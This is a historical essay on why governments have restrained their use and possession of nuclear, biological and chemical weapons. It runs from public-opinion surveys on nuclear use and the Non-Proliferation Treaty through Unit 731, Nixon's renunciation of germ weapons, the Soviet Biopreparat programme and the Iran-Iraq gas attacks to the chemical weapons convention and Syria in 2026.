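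*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) used a scenario with a much higher death toll, modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. Iran attacks an American warship, the United States invades, and the war stalls. The president can continue the ground war, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 per cent when it would kill 2 million. In both cases, nearly 60 per cent said they would approve if the president had already used it.

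*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Iran story with 2,957 Americans in the autumn of 2024 but varied the number of soldiers at risk. When the story gave no figure for American deaths, about one person in seven chose the nuclear strike. At 100 deaths, more than a fifth did. At 40,000, support reached 50 per cent for the bomb that would kill 100,000 Iranians and 36 per cent for the one that would kill 2 million. Support was lower than in 2017, when a majority backed the smaller strike to save 20,000 soldiers. The 2024 participants were paid online volunteers, with roughly equal numbers from each party, so the lower support does not necessarily mean that opinion has shifted.

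Slovic and colleagues also found that people who had first seen only the bomb that would kill 2 million became more willing to use a nuclear weapon once they could choose one that would kill 100,000. Dulles had hoped that smaller weapons would have this effect. The finding is worrying because the norm against nuclear use depends on a clear line between nuclear and conventional weapons, and governments are investing in accurate, low-yield warheads.

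Critics have attacked the method more than the figures. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that invented stories leave out real political stakes, and they ran their own experiment before the 2016 presidential election using Donald Trump's actual remarks about nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, calls the evidence from such studies impressive but contested, and the theory behind them problematic. It is also unclear whose beliefs matter, since survey respondents have only a few minutes to answer and no allies to consult. The political scientist Reid Pauly examined old war games and found that the American officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

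The surveys are still strong evidence against the strongest version of Tannenwald's claim, that use has become almost unthinkable, but they fit the weaker version better. Most people in nearly all of the 2024 conditions opposed using the bomb, whereas about 86 per cent of Americans had approved of its actual use in 1945. But if public opinion held Eisenhower back, a president fighting a war with heavy losses could not count on the public to remain opposed, as Allen had warned Truman's government in 1948.

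### Keeping the group small

By 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy had warned the year before that fifteen, twenty or twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. Despite their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent this, and in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of a treaty to do so. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970.

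The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anybody or help others make them. All other members promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

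The Non-Proliferation Treaty barred the five recognised nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons and barred all other members from possessing them. It did not forbid the five to use their weapons. In 1978 the nuclear powers made separate promises, with exceptions, not to use them against members that had none, but these promises were political and not legally binding.

The result is impressive compared with Kennedy's forecast. About 190 countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only nine have nuclear weapons in 2026. Besides the original five, these are Israel, India and Pakistan, which never joined, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

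The treaty was not the only reason so few countries acquired nuclear weapons. A bomb is expensive and difficult to make, American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less need for one, and American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Many members did not want nuclear weapons anyway. Still, inspections gave members some assurance that their neighbours were also abstaining, and a member government that wanted a bomb had to break its promise or work in secret.

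India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and many members share the complaint. Members without the bomb gave it up permanently, while the five recognised nuclear powers accepted only a duty to negotiate on disarmament, with no deadline. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, and those without the bomb lost much of their leverage. Many of them turned to a treaty adopted in 2017 that bans nuclear weapons, but no country with the bomb has joined it.

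A small group of holders thus restrained others more successfully than itself. Unlike Baruch's plan, the treaty let the holders keep their weapons, which made it acceptable to them but left a grievance that persists.

### Nuclear restraint in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported informal understanding between the two governments to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time. In August, when there was still no dialogue, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the United States preferred to seek a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should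 have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

Restraint on testing has held up better, but its legal support is weak. After India and Pakistan tested in 1998, North Korea was the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device by the end of 2025. But the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions has never entered into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

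Russia has openly threatened to use nuclear weapons during its war in Ukraine. Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert days after the invasion in February 2022, and in November 2024 he widened the conditions for using them. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon, even though Ukraine has none to retaliate with and Russian forces suffered serious defeats in the autumn of 2022. A taboo against nuclear use is one possible explanation. Others are that Western governments warned of severe consequences, that China publicly opposed nuclear threats, and that a strike on dispersed Ukrainian troops might have achieved little.

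The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members met in New York in the spring of 2026 for a regular review. After four weeks they failed to agree on a final document, for the third review in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) explains that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were subject to international inspection. Two countries with the bomb, one of them outside the treaty, had attacked a member without it, which strongly supported the old complaint of inequality. Other members wanted the conference to address the inspectors' finding that Iran had broken its own obligations.

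The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes more narrowly that these meetings should not focus on regional disputes, which also caused the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022. The members still reaffirmed their general support for the treaty, which stays in force without a final document.

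On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) points out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on this principle 41 years earlier. The three leaders also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. However, Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

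## Biological weapons, 1932 to 2026

Biological weapons deliberately spread disease using bacteria, viruses or toxins (poisons made by living organisms). They require no uranium, and a country with a modest pharmaceutical industry could produce crude ones, so expense was a much weaker barrier than it was for nuclear weapons, where it kept most governments out. Even so, Japan is the only country known to have used biological weapons on a large scale in modern war, and it used them in China, which had none.

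### Japan's attacks in China

Shiro Ishii, an army doctor, began Japan's biological weapons work in 1932. The arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, describes how Ishii persuaded his superiors to set up Unit 731, a secret establishment in occupied Manchuria. There he mass-produced lethal bacteria, tested them on prisoners and Chinese villagers, and developed porcelain bombs to carry them. According to an often-repeated story, Ishii cited the Geneva Protocol's ban on germ warfare in favour of the programme, arguing that nobody would outlaw a weapon that didn't work.

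In 1940 Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese towns and villages, and outbreaks followed. In the port of Ningbo, plague killed about a hundred people that autumn. In 1942, during a campaign in Zhejiang province, Japanese units contaminated wells and food with cholera and other diseases, and some of their own troops then moved into the area. A Japanese prisoner later told American interrogators that more than 10,000 of these soldiers had fallen ill and 1,700 had died.

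Nobody knows how many people the programme killed. One of its senior officers testified in 1949 that at least 3,000 prisoners had died in Unit 731's experiments. Estimates of Chinese deaths from the epidemics range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. Plague and cholera also occurred naturally in wartime China, and some outbreaks continued long after the attacks, so historians cannot easily separate the deaths Japan caused from those it did not.

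When the Soviet army invaded Manchuria in August 1945, the staff killed the remaining prisoners, blew up buildings and fled. American intelligence officers found Ishii in Japan and gave him immunity from prosecution in exchange for his data on human experiments. The Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese servicemen at Khabarovsk in 1949 and convicted all of them, but the American government dismissed the trial as propaganda.

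Twenty years later, American officials were still leaving the attacks out of their secret papers. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) states that, as far as was known, nobody had used biological agents in modern times, though the same page lists Japan's use of gas in China. The officials who wrote it may not have known what Ishii had told their predecessors. Either way, the norm against germ warfare had survived a serious violation partly because few people outside China and the Soviet Union acknowledged the attacks, and most of the men responsible went unpunished.

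### The American arsenal

The Soviet Union began a biological weapons programme in 1928. Britain started one in 1934 because it feared Germany, although Hitler took little interest in germ weapons and the German effort never produced a practical one. Canada followed in 1940 and the United States in 1942. In the spring of 1944 Churchill asked the Americans for 500,000 anthrax bombs, to use if Germany attacked Britain with germs first. The Americans built a large plant in Indiana, which was still being prepared for production when the war ended.

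The American programme continued for another quarter of a century. In 1964 the armed forces ran twenty night-time trials in the Pacific, with an aircraft spraying infectious bacteria upwind of tugboats carrying caged monkeys. In the largest, a cloud 32 miles long travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious, which suggested that one aircraft could attack a whole city. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) lists the agents in the arsenal by the end of the decade: the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, to kill; three other agents, to incapacitate; and two fungi, to destroy wheat and rice.

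The arsenal was well tested but small. In 1969 the armed forces had only eight devices for spraying germs from aircraft and no missiles ready to deliver them. The programme cost $36.4 million a year. The agents decayed in storage, so the army had to replace them annually. It had stopped doing so that August while the government decided what to do.

### Nixon's review

Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in April 1969 because he expected criticism of them to grow. Congress and the press were already angry about the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. In March 1968 nerve gas from an army test had killed thousands of sheep in Utah. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) reports that the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson gave Kissinger, a former colleague,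 studies arguing that germ weapons were risky and of little use. Nixon's science advisers recommended destroying the stocks.

In October the staff of the National Security Council set out four choices. The United States could keep a full germ warfare capability, keep only the incapacitating agents, limit itself to research on both attack and defence, or limit itself to research on defence alone. The Defense Department recommended the last, and every other agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

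Nixon announced his decision on 25 November. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) committed the country to giving up all methods of germ warfare, including those meant only to incapacitate, and told Laird to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. It limited the programme to defensive research, which could include studying "offensive aspects" of germs where a defence required it. Nixon added toxins to the ban in February 1970. He also renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons but kept a chemical stockpile for retaliation.

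### Why germs and not gas?

Public pressure cannot be the main reason Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 but kept chemical ones. The tear gas, the herbicides and the dead sheep that drew criticism all involved chemicals, so if criticism had settled the matter, he would have given up chemical weapons first. Criticism does explain why he ordered a review, and it made a dramatic concession attractive. Tucker suggests that Nixon may have hoped to deflect attacks on his Vietnam policy while keeping the chemical weapons that the Pentagon valued more.

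Nuclear deterrence alone does not explain the decision to give up germs any better. The interdepartmental report included the argument that the United States did not need lethal germs to deter a germ attack, and the council's staff thought such germs would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. But the fullest case for relying on nuclear weapons is in the chapter on gas, and Nixon rejected it for gas. Nuclear weapons made it safe to give up germs, but they would have made it fairly safe to give up gas too.

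Nerve gas and germ weapons differed most in military value. Nerve gas works within minutes, and an army that replies with it forces the enemy to fight in masks and heavy clothing too. Germs take days to make people ill, and the council's staff doubted that anyone would detect a germ attack, or identify the attacker, in time to reply. They also thought that retaliation in kind "would probably achieve no military objective". They saw an advantage in incapacitating germs only for a country that struck first at an unprepared enemy that could not escalate. Japan had been in much the same position in China. The United States, then fighting in Vietnam, gave up the option of such an attack as well.

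Officials also called germ weapons unpredictable and hard to control, but this was more doubtful. Tucker points out that the field trials had shown the weapons to be fairly predictable, and that the agents in the American stockpile did not spread from person to person. According to a footnote in the interdepartmental report, tests had also shown that the weapons could be controlled, except in a strategic attack. None of this affected the problem of delay.

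The remaining explanation is that the Americans did not want a cheap weapon of mass killing to spread to weaker countries. Meselson made this argument after a colonel at Fort Detrick, the army's germ warfare laboratory, told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. He recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that he soon realised the United States had an interest in keeping strategic weapons so expensive "that nobody could afford them but us". Tucker also finds this motive plausible. He thinks Nixon was telling other countries that germ weapons were useless when the secret trials had shown the opposite.

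The decision papers give this motive less support. The interdepartmental report warned that a country with even a limited industrial base could acquire crude germ weapons cheaply. But its list of arguments for and against keeping lethal germs does not mention the danger that other countries would copy the United States. Its closest remark is that if the United States gave up its own weapons, it would benefit from having others promise the same. The papers may understate the motive, since officials do not write down everything they think, and neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs.

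In *The Ban on Biological Weapons*, Ramsden (1971) weighed three possible reasons for Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons: public pressure, arms control (including the hope of stopping the weapons from spreading) and the difficulty of using germs in war. Ramsden, an army major with no access to the secret papers, concluded that the difficulty of use was decisive. The papers now available mostly support his conclusion. Nixon gave up a weapon that his advisers thought the country could do without, as people who explain restraint by how useful a weapon is would predict.

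### A treaty without inspections

In July 1969 Britain had proposed a treaty covering only germ weapons. Its draft banned producing, possessing and using them, along with research aimed at producing them for hostile purposes. It had no routine inspections, but a country could complain about a violation and have the United Nations investigate. Many delegations objected to separating germ weapons from chemical weapons. In September the Soviet Union and its allies proposed banning both, with each country policing itself.

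American officials recognised that the United States could not detect violations of the British draft treaty on its own, and that accepting one unverifiable treaty would make it harder to refuse others. But they argued that a country which had already decided to limit itself to research would be no less safe with the treaty than without it. This was reasonable, but it assumed that the other side's behaviour would not get worse, and the United States had much poorer intelligence on Soviet germ weapons than on Soviet gas.

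In March 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate on biological weapons separately from chemical ones. That August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts, as they had with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement, and entered into force in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological weapons, and they had to destroy any they held. The convention has no inspectors. The treaty banning possession of chemical weapons, which does have them, did not open for signature until 1993.

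The final text was weaker than Britain's draft. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The treaty also allows members to keep germs for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" in amounts that those purposes justify. Nobody could develop vaccines without this exception, but a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb. Delegates in Geneva had faced the same problem with chemicals in 1925.

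### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. Around 1973, a year after signing, its leaders approved a large expansion of their germ warfare programme. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and drugs. Prominent biologists, notably Yuri Ovchinnikov, had told the leadership that genetic engineering could produce more effective weapons. The programme also brought money to biology, which had suffered badly under Stalin. Former officials estimated that the programme eventually employed about 60,000 people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and built plants that could produce anthrax by the ton in a war.

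Many of these people believed the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, said he believed it until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found no programme. There were some grounds for suspicion. In 1964 J. H. Rothschild, a retired general who had run the American programme, said that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. Nixon later allowed secret defensive research that could include offensive work. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had violated Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax.

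The CIA's stock cannot have caused the Soviet decision, because it came to light about two years later. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has proposed that the cause was false reports of a continuing secret programme, which he argued American agencies had fed to Soviet intelligence to make Moscow waste money. This would fit the dates, but nobody has produced a record of the Soviet leaders relying on such reports. The beliefs of Alibek and his colleagues are also weak evidence of the leaders' reasons, since a government that wanted its scientists to break a treaty would have had a strong motive to tell them that the enemy was already breaking it.

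The first public sign of the programme came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the laboratory, but Meselson, among others, thought the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to Sverdlovsk and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

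Western governments learned the programme's true size from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989, and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that year that the programme had continued after 1972 and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and foreign inspectors never saw Russia's main military laboratories. The American government still accuses Russia of maintaining an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

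### One cheat among two

The science writer Ed Regis has called Nixon's renunciation "one of the grandest failures in recent political history", because the Soviet Union and others went on making germ weapons. Tucker thinks this is much too harsh. He believes many more countries would have sought germ weapons if the United States had not made them disreputable by giving up its own. In CBW Events (2026), Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings since 2006, also gives it much of the credit for germ weapons not spreading as widely as people had feared.

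Neither Regis nor Tucker can show what would have happened if the United States had kept its biological arsenal, but it is hard to see what the country would have gained. Keeping a stock of anthrax would not have helped it discover Biopreparat, and it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

The public part of the bargain was easy because there were so few leading holders. The council's staff thought that virtually any industrial country could produce germ weapons, so by that measure possession was already diffuse. But only the United States and the Soviet Union had advanced programmes. One president's decision ended the American programme, and a joint draft by the two countries then gave other states a treaty to join.

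Concentration also made cheating much more serious. A norm among many holders can survive a few cheats, but when one of only two countries with advanced arsenals cheats, half the dangerous capability remains. In this case, the Soviet arsenal also grew. Reciprocity could not help, because the United States could not respond to a violation it had not discovered. From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had a near-monopoly on large-scale germ warfare. Like Germany with its nerve agents, it kept the weapon secret and so gained no bargaining power from it.

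The superpowers' conduct fits the argument from usefulness quite well. American officials thought biological weapons had little value and gave them up, while Soviet officials evidently disagreed and kept theirs. Both governments had accepted the same treaty, so the norm against possession was weak for the government that still valued the weapons.

The norm against use held up better. No government is known to have carried out biological attacks like Japan's since 1945. The Soviet Union fought for nine years in Afghanistan against guerrillas who could not have retaliated with biological weapons. Alibek suspected that its army had used glanders, a disease of horses and people, but nobody has confirmed this. Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with germs and toxins before the Gulf War of 1991 but did not use them. Its opponents included the United States, Britain and France, which all had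 nuclear weapons, so it may have held back simply because it feared retaliation.

Regis attributes this restraint to the weapons themselves, which he considers poor because disease is slow and invisible and does not shock an enemy into surrender. Tucker gives more weight to a very old revulsion against poison and disease. The Soviet investment counts against Regis's explanation, since a government does not employ tens of thousands of people on a weapon it considers useless. But the Soviet Union may have been saving germs for a world war, in which case its restraint in smaller wars is weak evidence of revulsion. The record of restraint is also less certain than the nuclear one, because a germ attack can be mistaken for a natural event and a nuclear explosion cannot. Tucker notes that a government may already have used germs in an attack that doctors took for an ordinary epidemic.

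### Talks on verification, 1991 to 2026

After the Soviet programme came to light, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add the inspections it lacked. Experts studied possible methods from 1991, and formal negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The Bush administration doubted that the protocol could verify compliance and worried that it would expose commercial secrets and American biodefence research.

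In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a scientist in the army's defensive programme at Fort Detrick, who killed himself before any trial. If the FBI was right, the anthrax came from defensive research, which both Nixon's order and the treaty allow.

The treaty's complaint procedure has not filled the gap. Russia used it in 2022 to accuse the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. In the Security Council, only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

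Later that year the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), its mandate included compliance and verification, which ended a 21-year deadlock. Progress was slow until August 2026, when delegates agreed on most of a draft report. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) describes nearly all the passages on verification as settled, but these only list what future discussions might cover. The draft would also create two standing bodies, one to follow developments in science and one to promote cooperation. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding".

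The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on the 11th. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told delegates that the treaty still gave them no way to verify compliance and that artificial intelligence was making the means of developing biological weapons easier to obtain (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Some delegates have privately begun to ask whether a different forum might do more to control these weapons. Guthrie, in CBW Events, suggests the Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice, partly because it would cover investigations of alleged attacks. But the Protocol deals only with the weapons' use, so moving there would leave the ban on possessing them as hard to verify as it was in 1972.

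## Chemical weapons, 1980 to 2026

In 1980 governments could still legally make and keep poison gas, because the Geneva Protocol forbade only its use. The United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of it. Iraq had a laboratory and some half-built plants when it invaded Iran that September. It had made hundreds of tons of chemical agents by the end of 1984, and it became the first country known to have used nerve agents in battle.

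The United Nations' *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006) explains how Iraq developed chemical weapons so quickly. Iraq bought equipment and ingredients through a front called the State Establishment for Pesticide Production, which was believable because pesticide factories needed much the same supplies. Its chemists found production methods in foreign patents and open publications. Many other governments could therefore have done the same within a few years, so possession was already diffuse.

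### Iraq's attacks on Iranians and Kurds

Iran dates the first gas attack to January 1981. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* notes that independent reports took another year and a half to appear, and that the attacks became much heavier in the second half of 1983. By then Iraq was losing. Iran had pushed the Iraqi invaders out and was sending massed infantry after them. Iraq used mustard gas, which lingers, to keep the Iranians off the ground it was defending. Later it added the nerve agents tabun and sarin. Sarin disperses quickly, so Iraqi troops could advance through an area soon after shelling it.

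Iraq told inspectors that it had used more than 101,000 chemical munitions by 1988. The inspectors could not fully check the figure because Iraq said it had destroyed the records. Estimates of Iranian gas casualties usually range from 50,000 to 100,000, and most of these people survived.

Iraq also gassed civilians. *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (Asadzade, 2024) counts thirty attacks on towns and villages in the last phase of the war. In June 1987 Iraqi aircraft bombed the Iranian town of Sardasht, killing 130 people and injuring 8,000. On 16 March 1988 they attacked Halabja, an Iraqi Kurdish town that Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just taken, and killed about 5,000.

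Asadzade argues that chemical weapons did much to end the Iran-Iraq War, although most researchers think that gas has rarely decided a war. In April 1988, Iraq recaptured the al-Faw peninsula in 36 hours using nerve agents, and by then its missiles could reach Tehran. Hashemi Rafsanjani, the acting commander of Iran's forces, said that Halabja had shown what Iraq could do to a city such as Tabriz. When Ayatollah Khomeini explained why he had accepted a ceasefire, he cited "the enemy's extensive use of chemical weapons and our inability to neutralize them".

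Khomeini had sworn to fight until Saddam Hussein fell, so he had a motive to blame gas, since nobody could fault Iran for failing to withstand it. Iran was also short of money and volunteers, and Iraq's army had grown. Even so, gas clearly helped Iraq, so it is hard to argue that governments have renounced chemical weapons simply because they are useless.

Iran had little ability to respond with chemical weapons of its own. Eisenstadt, an analyst of Iran's armed forces, writes that President Ali Khamenei threatened retaliation in kind in March 1985, but finds no definitive proof that Iran carried it out. According to NTI's *Iran Chemical Overview*, Iran admitted in 1998 to having had chemical weapons near the end of the war. Iraqi intelligence examined a captured Iranian mortar shell and found mustard gas unlike Iraq's own. The Wilson Center sees this as a sign of small-scale experiments.

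Religious rules may also have delayed Iran's programme. Simonen, in *Chemical weapons, Ayatollah Khomeini and Islamic law*, treats Iran as an unusual case in which such rules could shape decisions about chemical weapons. The rules did not stop the government from threatening to use gas or from acquiring it, but for most of the war only Iraq had chemical weapons.

Outsiders did little to make up for Iran's weakness. UN specialists confirmed in 1984 that Iranian troops had been gassed, but the Security Council did not name Iraq until March 1986, and then only in a statement, never in a resolution. Western governments wanted Iraq to contain revolutionary Iran, much as Britain and France had wanted Italy's help against Germany while Italy was gassing Ethiopians. The United States knew Iraq was using gas and still gave it intelligence on Iranian positions. The Wilson Center notes that after Halabja,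 some American officials repeated Iraq's claims that Iran had used gas there too.

### Why Iraq held back in 1991

Iraq still had some 28,500 chemical munitions when a US-led coalition attacked it in January 1991 to free Kuwait, but it used none of them against the coalition. The same ruler had ordered gas attacks only three years earlier, so Iraq probably held back because of the enemy it now faced.

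On 9 January the American secretary of state, James Baker, warned Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that the American people would demand vengeance for a chemical attack. Aziz later said that Iraq had understood this as a nuclear threat. President Bush had privately ruled out a nuclear reply, but the Iraqis could not know that. Aziz had an interest in saying that only nuclear weapons had stopped Iraq.

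Iraq also faced practical obstacles. Coalition soldiers had masks and protective suits, which many Iranians had lacked. Coalition aircraft controlled the sky, and the ground war lasted four days. Some of Iraq's gas was poor quality and did not keep well. Any of these could explain why Iraq did not use gas in artillery or air attacks.

Coalition air forces failed to stop Iraq firing about forty missiles at Israel in the 1991 Gulf War. All of them carried ordinary explosives, although Iraq had built chemical warheads for that type of missile. Doubts that the new warheads would work may have played a part, but fear of a devastating reply from Israel, which had nuclear weapons, seems the better explanation. This was not strictly reciprocity, because the reply Iraq feared was not chemical. Saddam may also have been saving his chemical weapons in case coalition forces advanced on Baghdad, which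 they did not do in that war.

### The 1993 convention

The Iran-Iraq War alarmed many of the governments that had tolerated Iraq's chemical attacks. In 1985 a number of countries formed the Australia Group to coordinate controls on exports that could help make chemical weapons. By 1988 the head of the CIA was warning that as many as twenty countries might be developing them. The United States and the Soviet Union, which held the largest stockpiles, also had nuclear weapons and powerful conventional forces. They could therefore do without chemical weapons more easily than weaker countries, and they had good reason to stop the weapons from spreading.

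Negotiations on a complete ban had dragged on for years, largely because of disputes over inspection. In 1984 the United States proposed letting inspectors into almost any site at short notice. The Soviet Union had long resisted such visits but accepted the principle in 1987 under Mikhail Gorbachev. In June 1990, as the prospect of war in Germany receded, the two governments agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks.

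The United States still wanted to keep 2 per cent of its stock until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined the treaty, and to keep the right to retaliate with gas. Bush gave up both demands in May 1991, less than three months after American troops had defeated Iraq, which had chemical weapons, without using any of their own. Some Arab governments objected to renouncing gas while Israel kept nuclear weapons, and Egypt has stayed out of the treaty.

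The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Its members promise never to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", which ends the right of reprisal that many had reserved in 1925. They also may not develop, make, store or transfer the weapons. They must declare any stocks and factories and destroy them under the supervision of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague.

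The drafters also found a way to tell military chemicals from industrial ones, which the delegates of 1925 had lacked. Under the convention, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds an amount suited to that purpose. A waterworks may therefore keep chlorine that would be illegal in a bomb. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar rule but no inspectors, whereas the OPCW's staff visit ordinary chemical plants. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of another member's territory, though no government is known to have done so.

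Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. Russia and the United States owned more than nine-tenths of it, so an agreement between two governments covered most of the declared stock. Russia finished destroying its share in 2017 and the United States on 7 July 2023, eleven years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline. By then 193 countries had joined the convention, but Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not.

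These figures cover only what governments chose to declare. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

### Syria

Syria's government built its chemical arsenal largely to deter Israel but used it on Syrians. On 21 August 2013, during the civil war, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Arab News, 2026) attributes the decision to American and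 Russian pressure and the wish to avoid being bombed.

In 2014 the OPCW oversaw the removal of all the chemicals Syria had declared, and other countries destroyed them. Al-Bab (2025) points out that the OPCW had vouched only for the declared stock, and that Syria later admitted its first declaration had been incomplete. Some people had taken the removal to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

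Syrian government forces kept using gas. They attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin in April 2017, so they must have hidden some or made more. A chlorine attack followed in Douma a year later. The United States bombed Syrian targets after each attack, whereas no outside power had punished Italy in this way for gassing Ethiopia, or Iraq for gassing Iran. The first strike evidently did not deter the attack on Douma. Reports of gas attacks became rare after the second strike, but by then the government was winning the war.

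The diplomatic response was slower. In 2017 Russia used its veto to end a joint UN-OPCW investigation that had blamed Syria. The OPCW has no veto, and in June 2018 its members voted to let its own staff identify attackers. In July 2020 its council gave Syria ninety days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its treaty rights. In November 2023 they recommended collective measures against it, as the OPCW's *Speech at the 26th Chemical Weapons Demilitarisation Conference (CWD)* (2024) records. The same speech reports reasonable grounds to believe that the Islamic State group carried out a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Marea in 2015.

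Syria's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let OPCW inspectors in. The old government had declared 26 locations, but *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (OPCW, 2026) cites information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including some rockets of the type that had hit Ghouta. The new authorities also reported that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

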